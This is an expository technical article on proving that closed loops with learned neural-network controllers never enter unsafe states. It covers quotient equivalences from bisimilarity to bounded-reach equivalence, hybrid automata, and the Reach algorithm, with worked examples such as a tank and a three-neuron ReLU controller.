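# Bounded-Reachability Quotients and Bisimulation in the Safety Verification of Learned Controllers

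## What has to be proved about a learned controller?

A controller is the part of a machine that reads the machine's condition and sets its next action, such as how hard a car brakes or how large a dose a patient gets. A learned controller does this with a program, usually a neural network, that engineers have trained on data. Safety verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that the machine will never enter a dangerous condition while that program controls it.

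A physical system has infinitely many possible states, so nobody can check them one at a time. One solution is to merge states that behave alike into classes and, if there are finitely many classes, check those instead. The result depends on how alike two states must be to belong to the same class. In *A Classification of Symbolic Transition Systems*, Henzinger, Majumdar and Raskin ranked five standards of likeness. The strictest, *bisimilarity*, requires two states to match each other move for move indefinitely. The loosest, *bounded-reach equivalence*, requires only that they can reach the same named situations within d steps, for every number d. The loosest standard merges more states, so it yields finitely many classes more often. It is less obvious that this standard preserves enough to prove safety, or that a system with a learned controller has finitely many classes under either standard.

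### The closed loop

Control engineers call the thing under control the *plant*, whether it is an aircraft or a patient. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, model plant and controller as two functions. The state x is a list of real numbers, such as positions and speeds. Once per control period the controller computes a command u = N(x), the plant moves to a new state P(x, u), and the cycle starts again. Composing the two functions gives a single map from each state to the next,

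x ↦ P(x, N(x)),

and a run is the sequence of states that comes from applying this map again and again. The *closed loop* is controller and plant together, as this one system.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition of ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition between verification tools with 12 benchmarks. One of them, adaptive cruise control, is typical in scale. Its state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of two cars. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with five layers of 20 neurons takes in the set speed, the desired time gap, the rear car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed, and outputs an acceleration. The state has to include everything the next step depends on. In VerticalCAS, a benchmark in which a system advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, the state includes the previous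 advice because it determines which of nine networks runs next.

Each neuron in such a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a function to the sum. The most common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning it divides the state space into finitely many polyhedra and follows one linear formula on each. Another choice is tanh, which maps any number smoothly into the range between −1 and 1, and a network that uses it has no such linear pieces.

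Engineers train these networks because deriving a control law is hard when the plant is nonlinear. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, add that networks are expressive enough to yield controllers for nonlinear plants in general. Some of the ARCH-COMP networks imitate an older controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step, while the one that docks a spacecraft was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. Sometimes engineers use networks to save storage. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, started out as a large lookup table, and Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, recount that a set of networks compressed it by a factor of 1000. Because the weights in each case come from fitting, there is no derivation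 to inspect for a proof of safety, and safety has to be proved after training.

In a real plant, the same command in the same state does not always have the same effect, so models usually give a state several possible next states, one for each disturbance that could occur. One ARCH-COMP benchmark, a simple model of a car, adds an unknown error of up to 10⁻⁴ in either direction to the acceleration. In VerticalCAS the uncertainty comes from the pilot, who may respond to the advice "do not climb" with any of three downward accelerations between a quarter and a third of gravity. For an aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second, the tool CORA proved the encounter safe assuming the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation when the pilot always chooses the one that leads closer to the intruder. A safety proof therefore has to cover every possible next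 state.

### The requirement

Let X₀ be the set of initial states and U the set of unsafe ones. The loop is safe if

for every x₀ in X₀ and every k = 0, 1, 2, …, no run from x₀ is in U after k steps.

With disturbances, "no run" covers every sequence of choices that the disturbances allow. There is no upper limit on k. As Schilling and Zimmermann observe, a safety failure is a matter of reachability, since the loop is unsafe exactly when some initial state can reach U in finitely many steps.

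The formula covers the plant's state only at the control instants, so a brief visit to U between two of them would go undetected. Bak and Tran, who check for collisions once a second, note that conservative methods can account for such visits, essentially by enlarging the initial set before the step-by-step analysis begins. The rest of the theory can then consider only discrete steps.

Much of what the literature calls neural network verification concerns a weaker property, one of a single network evaluation. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, illustrate the difference with a robot that can go forward, left or right. When an obstacle is directly ahead, the network must never choose "forward", for any sensor noise within a given bound. One can check this without knowing how the robot moves. The closed-loop requirement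 is that no run from the initial set ever reaches a collision, which depends on how the robot moves at every step. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy may be robust at each step and still violate safety, because small errors accumulate over a long run.

A well-known property of the ACAS Xu networks requires a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran instead examined whether the aircraft could collide in the closed-loop system. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, immediate execution of every command and an intruder that only flies straight. They then searched backwards from collisions in a version of the system with rounded states. Within a minute, the search found starting points from which the original, unrounded system also collided. In one of these encounters, the system turned the aircraft back when it was already moving clear of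 the intruder's path.

A one-step property can still support a closed-loop proof when combined with the right knowledge of the plant. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) proved safety this way for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys at high concentrations. Let c be the concentration in the blood when the network chooses a dose. They required that whenever c is at or below the safe limit, c plus the peak contribution of the new dose is too. The peak has an explicit formula, so the condition is linear in the network's output, and an automatic verifier can check it on the network alone. A separate machine-checked proof, by induction on the number of doses, then shows that the concentration stays within the limit for ever, as long as the interval between doses is no shorter than the time a dose takes to peak. The proof depends on a simplified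 model of the body in which each dose's contribution rises once and then decays. For two aircraft in a turning encounter, no comparably simple condition on a single command is apparent.

Safety over a fixed number of steps is also weaker than the requirement. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead suddenly brakes, and the tools have to show that the rear car keeps a safe distance for the next 5 seconds, or 50 control periods. They don't have to show anything about later periods. All 12 benchmarks in the 2026 competition have a similar time limit, the longest being 40 seconds for the docking spacecraft.

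### Why sampled runs and step-by-step bounds fall short

Simulating the loop many times can reveal a failure but cannot prove safety, because infinitely many initial states remain untried and each simulation eventually stops. This limit matters in practice because failures can be too rare to show up. Bak and Tran simulated ACAS Xu in 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. When both aircraft started at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes and were closing vertically, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained no collisions. The simulations also missed some kinds of failure. In the collisions they produced for closing encounters, the aircraft carrying the avoidance system never flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search had found a collision in which it flew at 964.

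Verifiers therefore reason about sets of states. Methods for a single network evaluation are the most mature, and only one of the formal methods that Marzari and colleagues tabulate covers many steps. For the whole loop, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes several approaches. One computes the set of states reachable from X₀ and checks that it does not overlap U, or works backwards from U and checks that the result does not overlap X₀. Another looks for a certificate, a numerical function that is negative on X₀, positive in U, and never crosses zero during a run. A third replaces the system with a discrete model and explores that model exhaustively.

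In the forward computation, Li and colleagues enclose all possible next states in a box, then repeat the step from that box. Each box is slightly too large, and the excess carries over into the next one. Sirman and colleagues conclude that such tools cannot give guarantees for unlimited time. For the docking spacecraft, simulated runs looked stable, but the set that CORA computed grew so fast that the tool could not reach a verdict even for 40 seconds.

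Manganaris and colleagues see the field relying more on scalable numerical methods and moving away from discrete models, which scale worst. But where a discrete model can be built, verification with it is not limited to a fixed time horizon, and if the model is faithful enough, it can also be used to prove that a system is unsafe.

### From infinitely many states to a finite graph

The discrete model starts from a *transition system*, which is a set of states and a rule that assigns to each state its set of possible next states. The closed loop is a transition system in which each state x has a single next state, P(x, N(x)), unless there are disturbances, in which case it has more than one. Henzinger and colleagues add a finite number of *observables*, the named sets of states that can be used to state a requirement. The complement of an observable is also an observable. The safety question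 needs only two observables, "unsafe" and "not unsafe".

A computer cannot store an arbitrary infinite set, so it works with *regions*, sets that have a finite description. A finite union of polyhedra is a typical region, since a list of linear inequalities describes it completely. Henzinger and colleagues require that a program can intersect and subtract regions, test whether a region is empty, and decide whether a given state belongs to it. It must also be able to compute the *predecessor operation*,

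Pre(σ) = { x : at least one possible next state of x lies in σ }.

When there are disturbances, a state belongs to Pre(U) if at least one of them would push it into U. This pessimism is appropriate for safety.

Suppose an equivalence relation sorts the states into classes. The *quotient* is the transition system whose states are these classes. It has a transition from class A to class B if at least one state in A has a next state in B, and a class is unsafe if it contains an unsafe state.

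A tank whose level x lies between 0 and 10 illustrates the construction. The plant is P(x, u) = x + u, and the controller is a single ReLU neuron, N(x) = max(0, 6 − x). The controller fills the tank to 6 if the level is lower and otherwise does nothing, so the next level is max(x, 6). The unsafe set U is the interval [5.5, 7]. Then Pre(U) is [0, 7], because every level below 6 jumps to 6 and the levels from 6 to 7 stay where they are. Applying Pre again gives the same interval. The infinitely many levels therefore fall into three classes: [0, 5.5), from which the tank enters the unsafe band in one step; the band itself, which the tank never leaves; and (7, 10], where the tank also stays forever. The quotient is a graph with three nodes, which is enough to decide safety for every initial level at once.

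Less trivial systems can collapse in the same way. Henzinger and colleagues analyze a protocol that lets two computer processes take turns using a shared resource. Its counters range over all the natural numbers, yet a bisimulation groups its states into 72 classes.

If the quotient is finite, graph search can determine whether an unsafe class is reachable. The search marks every class that contains an initial state, then repeatedly marks every class to which a marked class has a transition, and stops when a round marks nothing new. With n classes, the search covers runs of any length in at most n rounds, because every reachable class can be reached by a path that visits no class twice.

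If the search marks no unsafe class, the original loop is safe, however the states are merged. Every run of the loop traces a path through the quotient, so a run into U would give a path to an unsafe class. A marked unsafe class does not by itself prove the loop unsafe, because a path in the quotient may enter a class through one state and leave it through another, with no single run behind it. For example, if all the safe levels of the tank are merged into one class, that class has a transition to the unsafe band because the low levels do. The search then raises an alarm for a tank that starts at 8, although its level never changes. To exclude such false alarms, an equivalence must separate states whose futures differ in relevant ways, and the five equivalences of Henzinger and colleagues differ in which ways count as relevant.

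## What are the five equivalences, and what does each preserve?

The five equivalences compare the futures of two states in less and less detail. For each one, Henzinger and colleagues identify the systems whose quotient is finite, a procedure that stops on exactly those systems, and a logic that the quotient preserves. These systems form the classes STS1 to STS5, where STS stands for *symbolic transition system*. Each class of systems contains the one before it, because a coarser equivalence never has more equivalence classes than a finer one. A quotient preserves a logic if each formula holds in a state exactly when it holds in that state's equivalence class.

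### Computing with regions

A transition system is symbolic if its regions support the operations introduced earlier: Pre, intersection, difference and the emptiness test. A program can then check whether it has already computed a region by testing whether the differences between that region and an earlier one are empty in both directions. Each operation finishes, but a program that keeps repeating them may run forever because every round can produce new regions.

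Each procedure starts with the observables, applies its operations to every region found so far, and stops when a round adds nothing new. The simplest is *predecessor iteration*, which uses only Pre. For the tank, it starts with the unsafe band and its complement. The first round adds [0, 7] and (7, 10], and the second adds nothing. Grouping the levels that lie in the same regions gives the same three classes as before.

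Such a procedure stops exactly when the quotient is finite. Every region it generates is a union of equivalence classes, and n classes have only 2ⁿ unions, so if the quotient is finite, the procedure eventually runs out of new regions. Conversely, once the procedure has stopped, no further operation can separate two states that lie in exactly the same regions, so those states are equivalent. Finitely many regions can sort the states into only finitely many such groups, so the quotient is finite. The five procedures differ in the operations they use or in the test for stopping, and each corresponds to one equivalence.

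### Matching moves: bisimilarity and similarity

A *simulation* is a relation between states such that, if v simulates u, then u and v belong to the same observables, and for every possible next state of u, some next state of v simulates it. Two states are *bisimilar* if a symmetric simulation relates them, so the matching works in both directions at every step.

The definition is easier to apply as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks one of the two states and makes a move from it. The defender must then move from the other state to one with the same observables as the attacker's new state. The next round starts from the two new states, and the attacker may again pick either one. The original states are bisimilar if the defender can keep answering forever.

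*Similarity* requires only that u simulates v and v simulates u, possibly by two different simulations. In the game, the attacker chooses a side at the start and has to keep it.

A small system shows the difference. Two of its states never change: *home*, which is safe, and *crashed*, which is unsafe. Three others are currently safe. A disturbance can take *open* to either *home* or *crashed*, while *rescued* always leads to *home* and *doomed* always leads to *crashed*. Two more safe states are *u*, which can lead to *open* or *rescued*, and *v*, which always leads to *open*. These two states simulate each other, since *open* can match any move from *rescued*. But they are not bisimilar, because the attacker can move from *u* to *rescued*, and the defender has to answer by moving from *v* to *open*. The attacker can then switch sides and move from *open* to *crashed*, which the defender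 cannot match from *rescued*.

The procedure for bisimilarity, *partition refinement*, uses Pre, intersection and difference. The difference operation is what separates u from v. If S is the set of safe states and U the set of unsafe ones, the region

Pre(S \ Pre(U))

contains every state that can move to a safe state from which no crash is possible at the following step. It contains u but not v. The procedure for similarity, *intersection refinement*, uses only Pre and intersection, and it never generates a region that separates the two.

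Bisimilarity preserves the *μ-calculus*, a logic that builds formulas from observables with "and", "or", "some next state satisfies" and "every next state satisfies". It also has operators for the smallest and the largest set that solves an equation. The states that can reach U, for instance, form the smallest set X with

X = U ∪ Pre(X).

The states from which every run stays safe forever form the largest set X of safe states whose next states are all in X. The μ-calculus is expressive enough to include the standard branching-time logics, CTL and CTL*.

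Similarity preserves two fragments of it. The existential fragment allows only "some next state", and the universal fragment allows only "every next state". The formula "some next state is such that every state after it is safe" is true of u and false of v, but it needs both operators, so it is in neither fragment. Safety, meaning that every run stays out of U, needs only "every next state", so it is in the universal fragment.

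The two-process bakery protocol, the one with 72 classes, shows how an infinite system can have a finite quotient even under bisimilarity. Each process is idle, waiting or using the resource. A process that wants the resource takes a ticket one higher than the other's. It may proceed if the other has no ticket (recorded as zero) or if its own number is lower, with ties going to the first process. Only a few facts about the ticket numbers affect what happens next. Henzinger and colleagues therefore group the states by the condition of each process (3 × 3 possibilities), whether each ticket is zero (2 × 2) and whether the first ticket is at most the second (2), which gives 72 combinations. Only 45 of these contain states, because a ticket of zero cannot exceed another ticket.

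### Matching runs: trace equivalence

A *trace* of a state is the sequence of observables along one of its runs. Two states are *trace equivalent* if they have the same traces, finite and infinite. Trace equivalence compares complete runs, so it no longer matters when a run's outcome becomes settled.

The state v, whose next state is always open, has the same infinite traces as a safe state w whose next state can be either rescued or doomed. One trace is safe forever, and the other is safe for one more step and then unsafe forever. But w does not simulate v, because both outcomes are still possible after one step from v and only one is possible after one step from w. The region Pre(Pre(S) ∩ Pre(U)) contains v but not w.

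Generating that region requires intersecting two sets that both result from Pre. *Observation refinement*, the procedure for trace equivalence, does not do this, because it applies Pre but intersects regions only with observables. It can generate Pre(S ∩ Pre(U)), the set of states with a run that is safe after one step and unsafe after two. Each intersection adds a condition on the current state of one run, so it cannot require a second run that branches off.

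The matching logic is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), whose formulas describe single runs with words such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". A typical requirement is "after every alarm, the valve eventually closes". A state satisfies a formula if every run from that state does. In the 2005 journal version of the classification, Henzinger and colleagues extend the result to all ω-regular properties, which are the properties of infinite sequences that a finite automaton can recognise.

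In *Symbolic Model Checking for Rectangular Hybrid Systems*, Henzinger and Majumdar (2000) show how to check an LTL requirement with these operations. They translate the requirement's negation into a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that accepts an infinite sequence if it can read the sequence while passing through an accepting state infinitely often. They then turn the automaton into a μ-calculus formula in which at least one side of every "and" consists only of observables. Evaluating this formula generates only regions that observation refinement would also generate, so the evaluation stops whenever trace equivalence has finitely many classes. The result is the set of states from which some run violates the requirement.

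### Matching distances: the two coarsest equivalences

Two states are *distance equivalent* if, for every number n, they can reach the same observables in exactly n steps. A state may reach each observable by a different run.

Suppose a safe state p has two possible runs, one unsafe only after one step and the other unsafe only after two. A safe state q also has two possible runs, one unsafe after both the first and second steps and the other always safe. From either state, the system can be safe or unsafe after one step and after two, and is always safe from then on. So p and q are distance equivalent. They are not trace equivalent, because q has a run that avoids U and p has none. The region Pre(S ∩ Pre(S)) contains q but not p.

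Predecessor iteration, which uses no intersections, is the procedure for distance equivalence. The preserved formulas contain no "and" either. They combine observables, "or", "some next state" and smallest solutions of equations, and without "and" they cannot require two things of the same run. The negations of these formulas are preserved too. One property in this logic is that a run can reach U in an even number of steps. The states with this property form the smallest set X with

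X = U ∪ Pre(Pre(X)).

*Bounded-reach equivalence* replaces "exactly" with "at most". If u can reach an observable in n steps, then v must be able to reach it in n or fewer, and vice versa. For example, suppose two safe states each have only one run. The first state's run is unsafe only at step 1, and the second's is unsafe only at steps 1 and 2. Both states can reach the same observables within d steps for every d, so bounded-reach equivalence merges them. Distance equivalence separates them because only the second is unsafe after exactly two steps and therefore belongs to Pre(Pre(U)).

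The procedure for bounded-reach equivalence also iterates Pre, but it stops as soon as a round yields no new states, even if some of the regions are new. The equivalence preserves a logic that can express whether some run reaches an observable, either at all or within d steps, and by negation whether all runs avoid it.

The table compares the five equivalences. For each one, the last column gives a property that it preserves but the next coarser equivalence does not.

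| Equivalence and class | Operations besides Pre | Preserved properties | Property lost at the next coarser level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimilarity, STS1 | Intersection, difference | Full μ-calculus | Some next state rules out a crash at the step after it |
| Similarity, STS2 | Intersection | Existential and universal μ-calculus | Some next state leaves both outcomes possible |
| Trace equivalence, STS3 | Intersection with an observable | LTL and all ω-regular properties | Some run stays safe for ever |
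| Distance equivalence, STS4 | None | Conjunction-free properties and their negations | Some run is unsafe after exactly two steps |
| Bounded-reach equivalence, STS5 | None, with an easier stopping test | Reaching or avoiding an observable, with or without a step limit | Some run is unsafe within two steps (lost under reach equivalence, which sets no limit) |

In a closed loop without disturbances, four of the five equivalences coincide, so the only choice is between bisimilarity and bounded-reach equivalence. Each state has a single run, and the observables it reaches in exactly 0, 1, 2, … steps make up its whole trace. Two states with the same trace can match each other's only possible move at every step, so they are bisimilar.

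Those two can still differ greatly. For example, a wheel turns by √2 − 1 of a revolution, about 0.414, at every step. Its position x lies in [0, 1), and the observable U is the half with x < 1/2. From any position outside U the wheel enters U in one or two steps, and from any position inside U it leaves in one or two steps, so bounded-reach equivalence has four classes. But bisimilarity merges no two positions. Because the turn is an irrational fraction of a revolution, every run comes arbitrarily close to every point of the circle. For any two starting positions, there is therefore a step at which one run is in U and the other is outside it, so their traces differ. The wheel belongs to STS5 but not to STS4.

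### What the coarser quotients cost and save

The merging in STS5 is coarse enough to make some simple questions undecidable. Henzinger and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every system in STS5, whether a run can reach an observable in an even number of steps. Their proof uses two-counter machines, programs that store only two whole numbers. No algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it halts.

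A program can be encoded as a transition system with two copies of each intermediate configuration. The first copy leads to the second, which leads to the first copy of the program's next configuration, so each program step takes two transitions. Every first copy that is not final also has a shortcut to every final state. Any state that can reach a final state can therefore do so in at most two transitions, which makes the bounded-reach quotient finite. But a run that starts from the first copy of the initial configuration and takes a shortcut always has odd length. A run of even length can end in a final state only by following the program's own steps, so deciding whether such a run exists would also decide whether the program halts.

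A coarser equivalence can also be harder to compute. Henzinger, Henzinger and Kopke (1996), in *Computing Simulations on Finite and Infinite Graphs*, compare running times for a finite graph with n states and m transitions. Testing bisimilarity takes time proportional to m log n, and their algorithm for similarity takes time proportional to mn. Trace equivalence is PSPACE-complete, and all known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. They conclude that similarity is often the best choice for verification, because it merges more states than bisimilarity, can still be computed efficiently, and preserves all linear-time properties.

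*Process Equivalence Problems as Energy Games* (Bisping, 2023) uses a single game to decide the common equivalences from bisimilarity to trace equivalence. The attacker has a six-dimensional energy budget that limits the kinds of moves it can use to tell two processes apart. The budgets against which the defender can still win determine which equivalences hold. The algorithm takes exponential time, which is unavoidable for a method that includes trace equivalence, but in benchmarks it performed as well as the best algorithm for similarity alone.

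Building the quotient first is usually impractical for infinite systems, so Henzinger and colleagues evaluate the formula directly on regions, performing only the operations it requires. This evaluation always stops if the quotient is finite. It may also stop if the quotient is infinite, since a particular formula may need only a few of the regions that would separate all the classes.

### Hybrid automata

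Many examples in the classification are systems that mix switching with continuous change. In *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, Henzinger defines a *hybrid automaton* as a finite graph of modes and a finite set of real-valued variables. Each mode has a rule for how fast the variables change and a condition that must hold while the system stays in that mode. Each edge has a condition for taking it and may assign new values to the variables.

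Henzinger's thermostat has two modes and one variable, the temperature x. At the start, the heater is off and the temperature is 20 degrees. With the heater off, x changes at the rate −0.1x. The heater may turn on once the temperature falls below 19 and must turn on by the time it reaches 18. With the heater on, x changes at the rate 5 − 0.1x. The heater may turn off above 21 degrees and must turn off by 22.

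Such an automaton can be treated as a transition system in which a state is a mode together with the values of the variables. A step is either a jump along an edge or the passage of any amount of time within a mode, so, unlike in a sampled closed loop, the number of steps in a run is not the number of control periods. In the examples below, the basic observables are the modes, although several of the results also allow comparisons of a variable with a constant.

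A *rectangular automaton* is a hybrid automaton in which, in each mode, every variable changes at a rate between two constants. Conditions may compare a variable only with constants. A jump either leaves a variable unchanged or resets it to a value in a constant interval. If a jump changes the bounds on a variable's rate, it must reset that variable.

The thermostat is not rectangular, because its rates depend on the temperature, but constant bounds can enclose those rates. Between 18 and 22 degrees, the temperature falls at a rate between 1.8 and 2.2 with the heater off and rises at a rate between 2.8 and 3.2 with it on. This enclosure violates the reset rule, since the temperature keeps its value when the heater switches. An engineer could fix this by resetting x to an arbitrary value between 18 and 19 when the heater goes on, and between 21 and 22 when it goes off. The actual temperature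 at each switch is always within these ranges, so a safety proof for the looser model also covers the original thermostat.

Without the reset rule, reachability is undecidable. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) prove in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that this holds even if only one variable is a stopwatch, which pauses and resumes without a reset, and all the others are clocks, which run at rate 1. Reachability also becomes undecidable if jumps may compare variables that run at different rates. They prove both results by showing that such automata can imitate two-counter machines.

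### Where the hybrid systems fall

A *singular automaton* is a rectangular automaton in which every rate is a single number instead of an interval. If all the rates are 1, it is a *timed automaton*, and all its variables are clocks. Singular automata belong to STS1.

The proof for timed automata shows how a continuum of states can fall into finitely many classes. Suppose all constants in the automaton are whole numbers, which rescaling can ensure, and let K be the largest. If two clocks show 0.3 and 0.8, the second will reach a whole number first, as it will whenever both values lie strictly between 0 and 1 and the second is larger. All these pairs of values are bisimilar, because the automaton compares clocks only with whole numbers and a step may last any length of time. Above K, a clock's exact value no longer matters. A class is therefore determined by the mode, the whole part of each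 clock up to K, which clocks show exactly a whole number, and the order of the fractional parts. Singular automata with other rates also have finitely many classes, but the lines dividing them have different slopes.

Allowing rates to vary within intervals can destroy this structure. Henzinger describes a rectangular automaton with only two variables in which no two distinct states are bisimilar. However close two distinct states are, the attacker in the bisimulation game can eventually make a move that the defender cannot match.

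Similarity still gives a finite quotient for two variables, which places two-dimensional rectangular automata in STS2. Henzinger and colleagues (1996) prove this for nonnegative rates by treating simulation as a chase across a unit square. The automaton's rates determine the smallest and largest slopes at which a point can move. An evader moves first, and a pursuer has to match each arrival at an edge of the square. The pursuer moves at the smallest slope when it is above the evader and at the largest when it is below. If the evader reaches a point that the pursuer can also reach directly, the pursuer moves there and can copy every later move. Only the two extreme slopes therefore matter, and each alone gives a finite bisimulation. An automaton with k modes and largest constant c has O(kc⁴) similarity classes.

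They conjectured that similarity would also be finite for rectangular automata with more variables. In the same year, *State equivalences for rectangular hybrid automata* (Henzinger and Kopke, 1996) showed that similarity on rectangular automata can be plain equality too, even with only three variables.

Trace equivalence has finitely many classes for rectangular automata with any number of variables, so all rectangular automata belong to STS3. The proof replaces each variable with two new ones. One tracks the smallest value the original could have at that point, and the other tracks the largest. Both change at fixed rates, so the result is a singular automaton with twice as many variables and the same traces. For infinite traces, Henzinger and colleagues also assume that all intervals for initial values, rates and resets are bounded.

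The number of variables is the most common bottleneck in the analysis of timed systems, so Henzinger and Majumdar avoid doubling it. They work on the original variables with the operations of HyTech, a verification tool for hybrid automata. They prove that observation refinement stops on every rectangular automaton, even those on which partition refinement does not.

The classification gives no hybrid example specific to STS4. Its example for STS5 is a *network of rectangular automata*, which consists of a finite controller and any number of identical automata with one variable each. Each rule of the network changes the controller's mode and makes a fixed number of the automata jump together. The verification problem is whether a network of any size can reach a bad state, so one proof covers infinitely many networks. *Verifying Networks of Timed Processes* (Abdulla and Jonsson, 1997) showed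 how to decide this when every process has a single clock, and Henzinger and colleagues extended the result to rectangular automata. At least one network of timed automata lies outside STS4, so for these systems a procedure that waits for Pre to stop producing new regions may never finish.

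## Why is a finite bounded-reachability quotient enough for "never enters"?

Searching a finite quotient can raise a false alarm, as it did for the tank that starts at 8. Bounded-reach equivalence prevents this because it merges two states only if they are the same number of steps from an unsafe state. Any path to an unsafe class therefore implies a real violation.

### The proof

The *entry time* e(x) of a state x is the smallest number of steps in which x can reach the unsafe set U. It is 0 for states in U and infinite for states that can never reach U. Two bounded-reach equivalent states can reach U within d steps for the same values of d, so their entry times are equal. All states in a class A of the quotient therefore share one entry time, e(A).

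Suppose a state u can step to a state v. One way for u to reach U is to move to v and then follow the quickest run from there, so

e(u) ≤ 1 + e(v).

The same inequality, e(A) ≤ 1 + e(B), holds whenever the quotient has a transition from class A to class B. Such a transition exists only if some u in A can step to some v in B, and u and v have the same entry times as their classes.

If a path A₀ → A₁ → … → Aₙ ends in an unsafe class, then Aₙ contains a state of U, so its entry time is 0. Each step back along the path adds at most 1 to the entry time, so the entry time of A₀ is at most n. Every state in A₀ can therefore reach U within n steps. If one of them is an initial state, the loop is unsafe.

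Conversely, in any quotient, a real run that reaches U in n steps gives a path of n steps to an unsafe class. A class with no path to an unsafe class therefore contains only states that are safe forever. Together, the two directions show that the length of the shortest path from a class to an unsafe class equals the class's entry time.

The initial set X₀ need not be a union of classes. If X₀ contains only part of a class that has a path to an unsafe class, every state in that class can still reach U. The argument also works for an infinite quotient, and finiteness is needed only to guarantee that the search ends.

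### Runs that exist only in the quotient

A path of n steps in the quotient implies an entry within n steps, but the real run may look different from the path. In the small system from the previous section, *open* can lead to *home* or *crashed*, and *doomed* always leads to *crashed*. If we add a safe state *waiting*, which can lead to *open* or *crashed*, then *open*, *doomed* and *waiting* all have entry time 1, so bounded-reach equivalence merges them. Because *waiting* can lead to *open*, the merged class has a transition to itself, and the quotient contains a path that stays in that class for 50 steps before it crashes. No real run does this, because a run from any of the three states crashes within two steps or not at all. The path implies only that each state can crash within 51 steps, which is true because each can crash in one.

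The merged class also has a transition to the class of *home*, so *doomed* can escape in the quotient although it cannot in the original system. This would matter if the question were whether some run stays safe forever. But "never enters" depends only on whether some run reaches U, and the extra transition does not remove any run that does.

In a loop without disturbances, invented runs can appear only after a visit to U. Each state has one next state, so outside U a finite entry time falls by one at every step, in both the loop and the quotient. After a visit to U, this can fail. For example, the four-class quotient of the wheel from the previous section contains a run that alternates forever between U and the other half of the circle. No real run alternates forever, because from every starting position the wheel eventually spends two successive steps in the same half.

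### The Reach algorithm

Henzinger and colleagues call the procedure for bounded-reach equivalence *Reach*. To answer a safety question, it starts from the unsafe set and keeps adding predecessors:

R₀ = U,  Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ Pre(Rᵢ).

The set Rᵢ contains the states with an entry time of at most i. The procedure stops when a round adds no new states, which a program can check by testing whether Rᵢ₊₁ \ Rᵢ is empty.

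Once a round adds no new states, no state outside Rᵢ can step into it, so later rounds cannot add any either. Rᵢ is then the set of all states that can ever reach U, and its complement is an inductive invariant, a set of safe states that no run leaves. The loop is safe exactly if X₀ and Rᵢ do not overlap. Checking this takes one more intersection and one emptiness test, and does not require building the quotient.

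Predecessor iteration, by contrast, stops only when a round produces no new *sets*. On the wheel, each application of Pre turns the half circle U back by about 0.414 of a revolution. Because the turn is irrational, the half circle never returns to an earlier position, so predecessor iteration runs forever. Reach starts with the positions from 0 to 0.5, adds those from about 0.586 to 1 in the first round, and fills the remaining gap in the second. The third round produces another new half circle, but R₂ already contains all its positions, so Reach stops.

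To obtain the quotient, Henzinger and colleagues run Reach once for every observable, including the complement of U. The run for the complement determines how quickly each state in U can leave it, and states that need different numbers of steps belong to different classes. The safety verdict does not need this information, so a finite quotient is sufficient for settling safety but not necessary. Suppose, for example, that a tank's level falls by one unit per step until it is below 1, where it stays, and that levels of 1 or more are unsafe. The predecessors of U are the levels of 2 or more, which are already unsafe, so the run for U stops after one round. But the quotient is infinite, because a level of 100 takes 100 steps to leave U, a level of 1,000 takes 1,000, and so on.

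### A controller with three neurons

A small learned controller shows the whole computation. Let the plant be x' = u, so that the next state is simply the network's output, and let the network be

N(x) = 0.7 + 5 ReLU(x − 0.1) − 10 ReLU(x − 0.2) + 5 ReLU(x − 0.3).

The unsafe set is U = {x ≥ 1}. The three neurons switch on at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The output is 0.7 up to x = 0.1, rises with slope 5 to a peak of 1.2 at x = 0.2, falls with slope −5 back to 0.7 at x = 0.3, and stays there.

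In the first round, Reach looks for the states whose next state is at least 1. On the rising piece, 0.7 + 5(x − 0.1) ≥ 1 holds from x = 0.16 onwards. On the falling piece, 1.2 − 5(x − 0.2) ≥ 1 holds up to x = 0.24. So

Pre(U) = [0.16, 0.24].

In the second round, a new state would need an output between 0.16 and 0.24. The output is never below 0.7, so no such state exists, and Reach stops. The largest finite entry time is 1.

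The run for the complement of U is just as short. Every unsafe state moves to 0.7 and is therefore outside U after one step, so the unsafe set remains a single class. The real line falls into three classes:

| Class | Entry time | Next class |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 1 | 0 | All other states |
| 0.16 ≤ x ≤ 0.24 | 1 | x ≥ 1 |
| All other states | Infinite | All other states |

Each class leads to only one class, so in this example the quotient is also a bisimulation.

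If X₀ = [0, 0.5], the initial states from 0.16 to 0.24 enter U at the first step, and the others never enter it. A test from five evenly spaced starting points, 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, would find no unsafe run. The runs from 0.15 and 0.25 come closest to U, but both go to 0.95, then move to 0.7 and stay there. The same three classes also determine whether the loop is safe for any other initial set. For example, a loop that starts between 0.3 and 0.5 is safe.

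For a larger ReLU network, Pre requires the same calculation on more pieces. Vincent and Schwager's *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) computes it exactly. It starts from one polyhedron on which the network is linear, finds the neighbouring polyhedra by solving linear programs, and continues until it has covered the input space. On each polyhedron, the inequalities that describe the target become inequalities on the input. Because RPM works through the polyhedra one at a time, it can report an unsafe input as soon as it finds one.

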